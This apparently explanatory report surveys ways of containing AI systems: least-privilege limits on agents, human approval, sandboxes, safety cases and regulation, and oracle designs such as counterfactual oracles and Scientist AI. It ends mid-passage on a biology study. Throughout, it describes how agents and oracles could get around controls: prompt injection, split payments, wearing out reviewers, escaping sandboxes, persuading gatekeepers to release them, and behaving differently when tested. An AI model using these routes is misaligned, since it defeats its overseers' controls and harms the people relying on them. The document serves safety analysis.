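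### Deciding what an assistant needs

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues introduced the DAP framework, a procedure for applying least privilege to AI systems. DAP stands for deployment context, affordances and permissions.

A developer first looks at the deployment context, which is where the system operates and what it does there. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets. Both work in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and it could spread quickly because the surroundings are complex and leave people little time to respond. Their initial list contains critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the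 benefits and safeguards.

The developer then goes through the affordances one at a time, asking whether the task needs each one, what the system could do with it, what harm might follow, and whether narrower permissions could prevent that harm. The developer also considers whether the system might persuade its users to give it more affordances, and weighs the benefit of each permission against the loss of oversight. For example, a system allowed to run any code on a computer can do so without the owner knowing.

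Stix and colleagues ask developers to consider every action that an affordance would enable. Developers can do this for a tool that looks up an order, but not for a web browser or a command line. Those who try to do it will often have to replace a general tool with several narrow ones.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant starts with access to the inbox, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. They first remove internet access, because the user can supply any information a reply needs. They also remove permission to delete messages, because archiving clears an inbox just as well. They then narrow the remaining access.

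The table below adapts their example to a company whose assistant also handles invoices. The last two rows are new, and the dollar limits are illustrative.

| Affordance | Before | After | Harm prevented or reduced | Task lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Every message | The current conversation | Passing one customer's messages to another | Answers that draw on older conversations |
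| Sending email | Anything to anyone | Drafts that an employee approves | Leaks, and promises the company can't keep | Instant replies |
| Deleting email | Any message | Archiving only | Permanent loss of records | Almost nothing |
| Attachments | Every file type | PDFs below a size limit | Some malware | Reading invoices sent as spreadsheets |
| Files | The whole company drive | One folder that only employees can fill | Sending out confidential files | Finding a contract without help |
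| Calendar | All details | Free and busy times | Revealing private appointments | Judging which meeting could move |
| Web | Any site | No access | Sending data to outside sites | Looking up a new supplier |
| Supplier records | Reading and editing | Reading only | Redirecting payments to a criminal's account | Updating a supplier's details |
| Payments | Any amount to anyone | Known suppliers, up to $500 a payment and $5,000 a day | Large losses | Paying large bills and new suppliers |

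Some restrictions make the assistant much less useful than others do. Replacing deletion with archiving barely affects its work, while requiring approval for every email removes much of the reason for having an assistant. Some restrictions also make others less necessary. To leak a confidential file, the assistant needs both a way to read it and a way to send it out. If it can open only harmless files, the company has less reason to review every attachment.

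In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a real supplier and asks the company to send future payments to a new bank account. With its original permissions, the assistant could treat the message as genuine, change the record and pay the next invoice. With the restricted permissions, it can't change the record, but it can still draft a note to the accounts department recommending the change, and an employee may follow the recommendation.

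The company also has to decide whether the assistant may ask for more access, such as permission to search old emails. Stix and colleagues think such requests could make the assistant more useful, but that users may agree without considering the consequences. They expect little risk of the assistant manipulating users into granting more access if it can't make these requests. They advise repeating the whole process when a more capable model replaces the old one or the inbox starts to receive more sensitive messages.

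### How each restriction works and fails

Limiting an agent to a short list of approved tools blocks all others, including ones nobody thought to forbid. But the agent then can't handle tasks its developers didn't foresee, and someone has to maintain the list. The method fails when an approved tool can do many different things, as a command line can.

Two tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and approving tools one by one would miss this problem. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 IBM developers who build agentic products, one developer described an agent that could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search. The developer's controls kept the agent from combining the two because the company had not approved Google Search to receive confidential data.

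Read-only access prevents an agent from directly changing or deleting anything. It suits research and summaries, but a person has to finish any task that ends in a change. The agent can still reveal what it reads if it has some way to send information out, such as a web search. Some actions that look like reading also change things. For instance, opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription. Text that an agent reads can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. Read-only access doesn't stop this attack, but it limits what a hijacked agent can do.

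A restriction on the account the agent uses is more reliable than one on a single tool, because the account restriction also covers the agent's own scripts.

Spending and rate limits don't prevent a harmful action, but they limit how much harm it can do before someone notices. If an agent can spend at most $c$ dollars a day and the company takes $d$ days to discover a fraud, the loss is at most

$$L = cd.$$

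With a limit of $5,000 a day and a check of the accounts every 20 working days, a criminal could take up to $100,000. Checking every day would reduce the maximum to $5,000. Cutting the daily limit to $250 would have the same effect, but daily checks would leave the $5,000 limit in place, so the assistant could still pay most of its bills.

An agent can easily evade a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into small ones, so a company needs to limit the total too. Even that can fail if each copy of an agent has its own allowance, because ten copies can then spend ten times as much. Spending limits will also delay some legitimate payments, since bills often arrive together at the end of the month. And they don't prevent harms that cost little to cause, such as one email that reveals a trade secret.

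### Human approval and approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each consequential action can stop harms that no fixed rule would catch. An employee may notice that a supplier has never charged for consulting before, or that a polite reply gives away a discount. Human approval is also the closest of these methods to Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys.

The main drawback of requiring approval is the attention it takes. If an assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to check, the reviewer spends more than three hours a day checking. If one request in 200 is fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5 percent of the time, and so will see little reason to read the requests.

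In responses to a US government consultation on the security of agents, two companies that sell them, Anthropic and Perplexity (which makes an AI search engine), described approval fatigue as a central weakness. People get used to approval prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers out or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

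Microsoft argues that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. Singapore's guidance for companies that deploy agents suggests asking for approval when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, when the agent's behavior is unusual, or when the user has set a boundary. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked before taking actions with effects in the outside world, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

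Fewer approval requests give the reviewer more time for each, but someone has to decide in advance which actions need review. If the agent's own model decides whether an action is unusual, a mistaken or hijacked model may not refer it for review. Fixed rules, such as referring every change to a supplier's bank details, avoid that problem but miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

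Approval also becomes weaker when the reviewer sees only what the agent has written. Suppose the assistant's summary reads "monthly payment to our printer," but the payment goes to a new account. An employee who approves the summary has not checked the payment, so the assistant has in effect approved it alone. The approval screen should take the amount and the account directly from the payment request.

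Experience may change how people supervise AI agents, not just make them careless. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents proceed without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. These users may have learned when an agent is likely to go wrong. But interrupting helps only if the user is watching and the action takes long enough to stop.

### Undoing actions and closing off the network

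Another approach is to let an agent act freely but make sure people can reverse its actions. For example, the agent could archive emails instead of deleting them. A company could also hold each payment for a day before releasing it, or save a copy of every file the agent changes. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. This avoids leaving a task half undone, such as a canceled order whose payment has already gone through.

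Keeping actions reversible takes storage and sometimes causes delay, but it requires much less attention than approval. It only works if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone and before other people have acted on the result. Some developers in the IBM interviews pointed out that not every action is reversible. A company can restore a deleted file, for example, but it can't undo a leak once a customer has read the file.

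A sandbox limits what an agent can affect, even when the agent runs its own code. Engineers usually restrict both the files the agent can reach and the network connections it can make. Anthropic argues that neither restriction works well alone. An agent with an open network connection can send out anything it can read, and one that can change any file may be able to alter the settings that restrict its connections. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default, and it can change files only in the folder where it is working.

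How much a restriction reduces an AI system's usefulness depends on the job. A coding agent without a network can't download software libraries or look up current documentation, so developers often allow connections to a few chosen sites. Each of those sites is a possible way out of the sandbox, especially if it lets visitors upload text or run code. Bugs in the sandbox software or mistakes in its settings can also let an agent out.

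Network isolation fits the email assistant poorly because its job is to communicate with outsiders, and every message an employee approves crosses the network boundary. A sandbox can keep the assistant away from the rest of the company's computers, but it can't block replies that give away secrets without also blocking helpful ones.

Some people run agents without a sandbox. Huawei Cloud warned its users that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the computer with the user's own permissions. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore takes control of the computer. The developers of an open-source agent can recommend isolation, but they can't force users to adopt it.

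A company's restrictions also apply only to the systems it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organization controls from agents that several organizations run under shared rules and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. When agents from different organizations interact, some failures come from the interaction itself, which no single organization controls.

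Suppose the company's assistant has no web access but can write to a supplier's agent that has it. The assistant could ask that agent to look something up or post something online. The supplier's agent is then an affordance that doesn't appear in the company's table. Requiring an employee to approve each outgoing message helps, but two agents can exchange far more messages than a person can read.

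### Putting the limits into a safety case

A developer who relies on restrictions may have to convince a regulator or customer that they work. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the parts of a safety case into types.

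A safety case consists of claims, arguments that support them and evidence for the arguments. Three types of claim concern an AI system's affordances. An actuation-limited claim is that the system can't directly operate certain equipment, such as factory machinery. An access-limited claim is that it can't reach certain networks or data. A tool-use-limited claim is that it can call only approved tools.

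Lee, Zhu and colleagues separate restrictions on tools, permissions and network access from claims about the model itself, such as that it doesn't know how to make a weapon or has learned to refuse. A filter that blocks harmful requests counts as a restriction because it sits outside the model, even though users may see the same refusal whether it comes from the filter or the model.

To support a claim about limits, a developer needs to inspect the mechanism that enforces it or have testers try to defeat it. For the invoice assistant, the evidence might look like this:

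- Actuation: the company claims that the assistant can't pay an account outside the supplier list. An inspector checks the bank's settings, and a tester uses the assistant's own login to attempt a payment to another account.
- Access: the company claims that the assistant can read only one folder. An inspector checks the permissions of its account, and a tester tries to open other files from inside the sandbox, both with the file tool and with a script.
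- Tool use: the company claims that the assistant can call only the listed tools. An inspector reads the program that runs the calls, and a tester sends it unlisted, malformed and disguised calls. The tester also checks that no approved tool can start another program.

In each case, the tester should attempt the forbidden action directly. Asking the model to do it isn't enough, because if the model declines, the tester learns about its propensities but not whether the restriction would have held.

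For the most important limits, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a set of rules never permits a forbidden action. The proof applies to a formal description of the system, so the developer also has to show that the real software matches that description. For example, a proof that a firewall's rules block a connection doesn't cover different rules that an administrator installs later.

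A system with no external network access can still leak sensitive data through the people who read what it writes, as someone does in most settings. An employee might paste its draft into an email, for instance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues give the example that such a system can't smuggle out sensitive data. Even if a deduction like this is sound, its premise may be too narrow, in this case because it considers only the network.

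If the model is capable of serious harm and only restrictions prevent it, Lee, Zhu and colleagues add two conditions to the argument: nobody will modify the system so that it can use those capabilities, and nobody will steal the model's weights. The restrictions on the company's assistant would not apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere.

Safety cases for AI can become outdated quickly. A company that rents a model from a supplier may not control when it changes, and new tools or data sources can invalidate old tests. Yet Lee, Zhu and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring after deployment. When the model changes, claims about restrictions should hold up better than claims about what the model tends to do, because the restrictions are in other software. But testers should still repeat their attacks, because a more capable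 model might find a way around a limit that the old model never tested.

### European rules and international recommendations

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. These companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety section applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling a model, took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

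Under the code, companies run quick evaluations at chosen points in a model's life. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists new affordances, wider user access and greater computing power as possible triggers for these evaluations. Companies must also consider what other software customers may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee. CSET notes that the affordances companies examine include the degree of human oversight, so removing an approval step could matter as much as adding a tool. The law firm BCLP lists staged access, in which a company gives a model to some users before others, among the code's example safeguards.

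The code applies to companies that provide models, not to businesses that build systems with them. A business that connects a model to its inbox and bank account makes most of the decisions in the invoice example but has no duties under the code, so the model's provider has to anticipate those decisions.

More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed to the scientific recommendations from an international exchange that Singapore organized in May 2026. Least privilege comes first among the ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The recommendations call for limiting an agent to what its current task requires, adjusting the limits as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for more access.

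An AI agent's developer should build checks that run before each tool call and detect attempts to gain more access. The business that deploys the agent should adapt the limits to its circumstances and decide which actions need fresh approval. Cloud companies should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. When people download and run an agent themselves, they take on much of this responsibility.

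The contributors found more agreement on least privilege than on most other principles, including in official guidance from Singapore, China and the United States, but it is not yet an enforceable rule. They designed the ten principles for agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused, and did not try to cover agents that work as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Least privilege would still limit what such an agent could do directly, but the agent would have a reason to look for gaps in its restrictions.

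### What developers do under commercial pressure

In the IBM interviews, eight of the 35 developers limited which tools their agents could reach or how the agents could use them, sometimes by making actions reversible. Seven had people confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Nine controlled which data and tools an agent could use, often by giving it the same access to data as the person it was working for. A more common approach, used by 15 developers, was to limit the agent's flexibility by fixing some of its steps or responses in advance. One team switched from an agent that planned its own work to a predefined workflow.

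Some of the developers' limits were only instructions to the model. Eight developers worried that agents would violate these instructions, and one said that the constraints "are not really constraints." Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because another language model did the checking. A second model may catch some of the first one's errors, but it can also make the same mistakes, particularly if both read the same misleading text.

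The numbers come from one company and from developers who had already worked on the risks of agents, so they don't show how common these practices are in the industry. They are also based on what people described in an interview, and some developers may have used restrictions that they didn't mention.

The developers interviewed gave several reasons why limits are hard to maintain. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after release as new attacks appear. Ten said that reducing risk competed with other business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

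As models improve, the economic pressure that Stix and colleagues foresee may lead even a company that starts out careful to loosen its restrictions, especially if its competitors have already granted broader access. The drawbacks of a restriction are also easier to see than its benefits, since employees notice each time a limit stops the assistant from paying a large bill, but not the fraud that the limit prevents.

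Commercial pressure sometimes also favors restrictions, since customers may refuse to buy an agent they don't trust. Lee, He and colleagues found that developers prioritized risks that threatened an agent's performance, its adoption by users or compliance with the law. One developer gave personal data high priority because clients were always worried about it. The developers gave less attention to broader harms, such as lost jobs. Customers are therefore likely to demand limits that protect themselves, but less likely to pay for limits that mainly protect other people.

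Access may also widen through a series of reasonable decisions. One suggestion from the Singapore exchange is to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Suppose the invoice assistant makes 3,000 payments of up to $500 without an error. If the payments are independent and equally risky, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. At that rate, errors would cost at most 50 cents per payment on average, even if the company lost the full amount each time. That is probably less than it costs to have an employee check each payment.

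If the company then raises the limit to $50,000, the same error rate could cost up to $50 per payment on average. The assumption of equal risk also becomes less plausible, because the assistant earned its good record under the lower limit, and criminals have much more reason to forge a $50,000 invoice than a $500 one.

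## Influence through answers alone

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant takes away all the assistant's tools, so that it can only answer employees' questions. The assistant can still cause a fraudulent payment by falsely telling an employee that a supplier has changed banks. It then acts through the employee, who can make the payment that the assistant can't.

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions and has no tools or actuators of its own. Its only affordance is that people read what it writes. If an oracle can still do serious harm, the strong claim about limiting affordances fails even in its most favorable case.

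### Talking the way out of a box

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether people could control a far more intelligent AI, whose goals might be flawed, by restricting it to answering questions. They considered this kind of system, called an oracle, because making an AI's goals safe had proved harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

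Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had tried to show that the people around an oracle are its weak point. Others kept suggesting that developers seal an AI in a computer and talk to it only by text, and insisted that nothing it wrote could persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat, with one of these people as its gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The games took place in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers released the AI.

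Yudkowsky played three more games when people offered stakes of thousands of dollars. According to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, the AI won the first and lost the other two.

Yudkowsky's suggested rules for the game help the AI in some ways and hinder it in others. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not consult anyone else. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can simply declare that the week has passed. But the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases the AI. A real system might get out by supplying a blueprint for a machine with a hidden purpose, which would not count as a win in the game.

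Neither player may reveal what they said, so nobody else can examine the arguments that worked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence." Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The games give a reason to doubt people who feel certain that nobody could persuade them, since the first two gatekeepers felt certain and were persuaded.

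Other people have played the game since. Readers of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by someone who lost as the AI, suggested that a gatekeeper could choose one refusal in advance and repeat it for two hours. With a real AI, a gatekeeper could also say that an argument is plausible, then sleep on it and ask other people what they think.

Even a low success rate might be dangerous if the AI gets many attempts. If each conversation has a 1 percent chance of ending in the AI's release, and the chances are independent, a hundred conversations have a 63 percent chance of at least one release. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers could learn from a near miss or require several gatekeepers to agree, but a widely used chatbot has far more than a hundred conversations.

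### What persuasion experiments have measured

Much larger experiments now show how far AI systems can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, and most then discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them.

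When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, a conversation moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and they also made more false ones. So a developer can make an oracle more persuasive without making it more intelligent, and a persuasive system may still give unreliable advice.

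Effects were smaller when people had stronger views. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported one of the two main candidates (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*). A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points.

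A survey participant loses nothing by changing an answer. But to cause harm, an oracle would often need people to do something they would regret, such as paying a false invoice. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to measuring this. In it, 1,242 Americans took a quiz that paid a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others.

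About 68 percent of the time, participants gave the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 60 percent for the human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than that of people who took the quiz alone, and participants earned less. They acted against their own interest without realizing it, though only small sums were at stake. Accepting a false statement about geography, however, is different from agreeing to do something that seems wrong or risky.

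None of these three experiments asked anyone to reveal a password, widen a system's permissions or release it from its restrictions. The box games came closer, but they involved five players and no real AI. An employee who controls access has usually been told to refuse such requests, can consult colleagues and could be fired for agreeing, so an oracle would probably find it harder to gain access than the opinion studies suggest. However, it may be able to do more than they suggest over months of conversation with someone who has come to trust it.

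### A short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made worst-case assumptions instead of estimating how persuasive an oracle might become. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward will find that answer and give it. They looked for designs that would be safe and useful even under these assumptions.

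A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it answers one question with yes or no. The oracle may still prefer an answer that would lead to its release, but it cannot send that answer. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably, so the designers would probably have to set the limit very low.

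The limit also has to hold across questions, as with the thirty yes-or-no answers counted earlier. If the designers trust any message of up to five bits, enough for 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be on the safe list, but together they might form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the designers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. For the same reason, each oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise, an oracle might spread a plan over a series of answers that each look harmless.

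Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers makes it much less useful. It can pick the most promising of twenty research projects, but it can't propose another or explain its choice. The choice is also hard to score, because a project may succeed without having been the best. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, and rewarding the oracle by how much better its choice does. The user then has to pay for a second project to evaluate the advice.

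The oracle can still influence events through its answers. If it has to predict which share will rise most next week, investors who read the answer may buy that share and make the prediction true. The design works best for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length but removes the reward for manipulating anyone. Usually, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero as soon as it has answered, and only then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no indication beforehand of whether its answer will be read.

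Let $F$ be the quantity that the oracle has to predict, $o$ its answer and $E$ the event that nobody reads it. If the reward is $-(F-o)^2$ when $E$ occurs and zero otherwise, the expected reward is

$$-P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F\mid E)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\bigr)^2\right].$$

The oracle can't affect the variance, because nobody sees its answer when $E$ occurs. It does best by setting $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the average outcome if nobody reads the answer. It gets no reward for an answer that persuades readers to release it, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

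Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the company earned a fixed profit $b$. If investors and customers saw the prediction $p$, they reacted to it, and the company earned $0.7b+0.6p$. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions that people read. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the prediction, but the company earned 7.8 when people saw it.

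An oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read would do best to predict 10.5 for that company, because 0.7 times 6 plus 0.6 times 10.5 is 10.5. Its prediction would be exactly right, but only because publishing it had raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to influence the profit this way, but it only forecasts what would happen if its users never saw the forecast.

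*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions that will prove false once they act on them. A counterfactual oracle can give such warnings because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. For example, it can predict a flood in a town that has built no defenses, and its readers can then build them. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read might avoid such a warning, or word it so that nobody acts on it.

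The design can't handle questions that can't be scored automatically. To ask whether a medical treatment works, users must be prepared to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer. They must also do without the answer on those occasions, and they can't ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to do that, it would make its prediction for a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model the oracle uses for planning, so users would not have to give up real answers.

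Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose, but a trained model might pursue something else. The short list would still give some protection, because it limits what an oracle can send, whatever its goals. The counterfactual design would give none, because it doesn't limit the length of messages and relies on the reward alone to keep them honest.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid giving the oracle a goal. In June 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build what it calls Scientist AI. LawZero says agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and its researchers aim to limit the first two while making the system highly intelligent.

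The core of the system is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030," and the output might be 0.05. Earlier proposals for oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligent system that already had goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a training method that should make the Predictor very unlikely to develop preferences about the world.

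The first step is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up human drives from the human writing in its training data. Software would separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data records that the company made the statement, and the Predictor estimates whether the product is safe.

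LawZero also requires that training reward the Predictor only for how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people read them. It illustrates the danger with a football player who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup while playing for Brazil. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a loss and then playing badly. The restriction also forbids choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well their answers turned out in use. A company that sold the system might find this hard to follow, because it would normally keep the version its customers liked best.

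Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks about them. In the example of the fictional companies, a user could ask what a company will earn if people read a forecast of 6, and get the answer 7.8. If several forecasts would each come true because people read them, ordinary software outside the Predictor chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

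An honest answer can also do harm, such as a correct answer about how to make a poison. Before releasing an answer, the software therefore asks the Predictor for the probability of harm if it releases the answer, $p_1$, and if it withholds it, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. For example, raising the chance of harm from 1 to 30 percent gives 3.7. Raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives 4.6, so the rule can block an answer that makes a very unlikely disaster much more likely.

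The latest result, from July 2026, is a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To carry out a complicated harmful plan, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many different answers in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that training has no reason to search for them. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins to favor some over others, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. They prove that

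$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\,R.$$

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured $C$ or $R$ for a real system. The proof shows that the chance is small if $C$ and $R$ are both small, but the argument that they are small is informal. A critic could accept the proof and still suspect that accurate prediction and hidden goals tend to develop together, which would make $C$ large.

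Bengio and colleagues' result does not cover honest mistakes, misuse of correct answers, or dangers that the training data give no sign of. They set out requirements for the software that sorts facts from statements, but have not yet supplied a complete method. The Predictor might also have knowledge that it can't express in words, which would make hidden goals harder to detect. They argue that such a system would still have to distort many answers to cause the kind of harm they consider.

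LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had nevertheless committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Refusing, checking and comparing

An oracle's users have defenses that the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games did not. They can ignore an answer, wait, ask a colleague or put the question to another system. They can also check many answers without trusting the oracle. A computer may need years to find two large numbers that multiply to a given product, but only a moment to check them. A program can also check each step of a formal proof, however persuasive or obscure the text around it.

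Comparing answers helps most when different systems make different mistakes. If three systems each give harmful advice 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will give harmful advice on the same question about once in 8,000 questions. That rate could rise to one in 20 if they all learned the same falsehood from the same websites. Several copies of the same model with a harmful goal might support one another's advice without communicating, since each could predict what the others would write.

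Users can also test an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, but it may behave differently when it isn't being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some current models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. LawZero's researchers recently found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence at which someone had disturbed their internal activity. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to notice that it is being trained.

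Advice that is hard to check is often the most useful, because people seldom need an oracle for what they could easily work out themselves. A manager who asks whether to enter a new market may wait years to learn how it went. Even then, the manager can't see what would have happened otherwise, and neither can a government that asks how to respond to a new disease. Users who followed only the advice they could verify would be well protected, but they would lose much of the benefit of a highly intelligent oracle. Users who came to trust the oracle after many good answers might stop checking even the answers they could verify.

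Users also lose the ability to refuse if a program acts on the answers. Connecting an oracle to tools requires no change to the oracle, since a tool call is also just text. A user who pastes every suggested command into a computer is doing much the same thing by hand, and a short script can do it faster.

LawZero itself plans to connect the Predictor to agents. The Predictor's first job will be to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. For instance, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences. This could make the agent safer, but if the Predictor underestimates the danger, the agent may install the patch before anyone reads the estimate.

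Other developers could use the same Predictor to choose actions. A program could list a thousand ways to make money, use the Predictor to estimate each one's probability of success, and carry out the one with the highest. Together, the program and the Predictor would form an agent, even though the Predictor only returns probabilities. Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of such agents from their proof.

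## Reaching the physical world through people, laboratories and robots

An AI system without a body can write instructions for mixing a chemical, but it can't mix the chemical itself. How much protection this gives depends on who or what will do the mixing for it. People, automated laboratories and some robots can all do it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from an AI's output to a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that outstanding performance on an intellectual task is not evidence for the later steps. For physical harm, one of those steps is turning correct instructions into finished work. The largest experiments on this step come from biology.

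### Beginners at the laboratory bench

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a model that could answer such questions could also help a beginner do laboratory work.

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping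 human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

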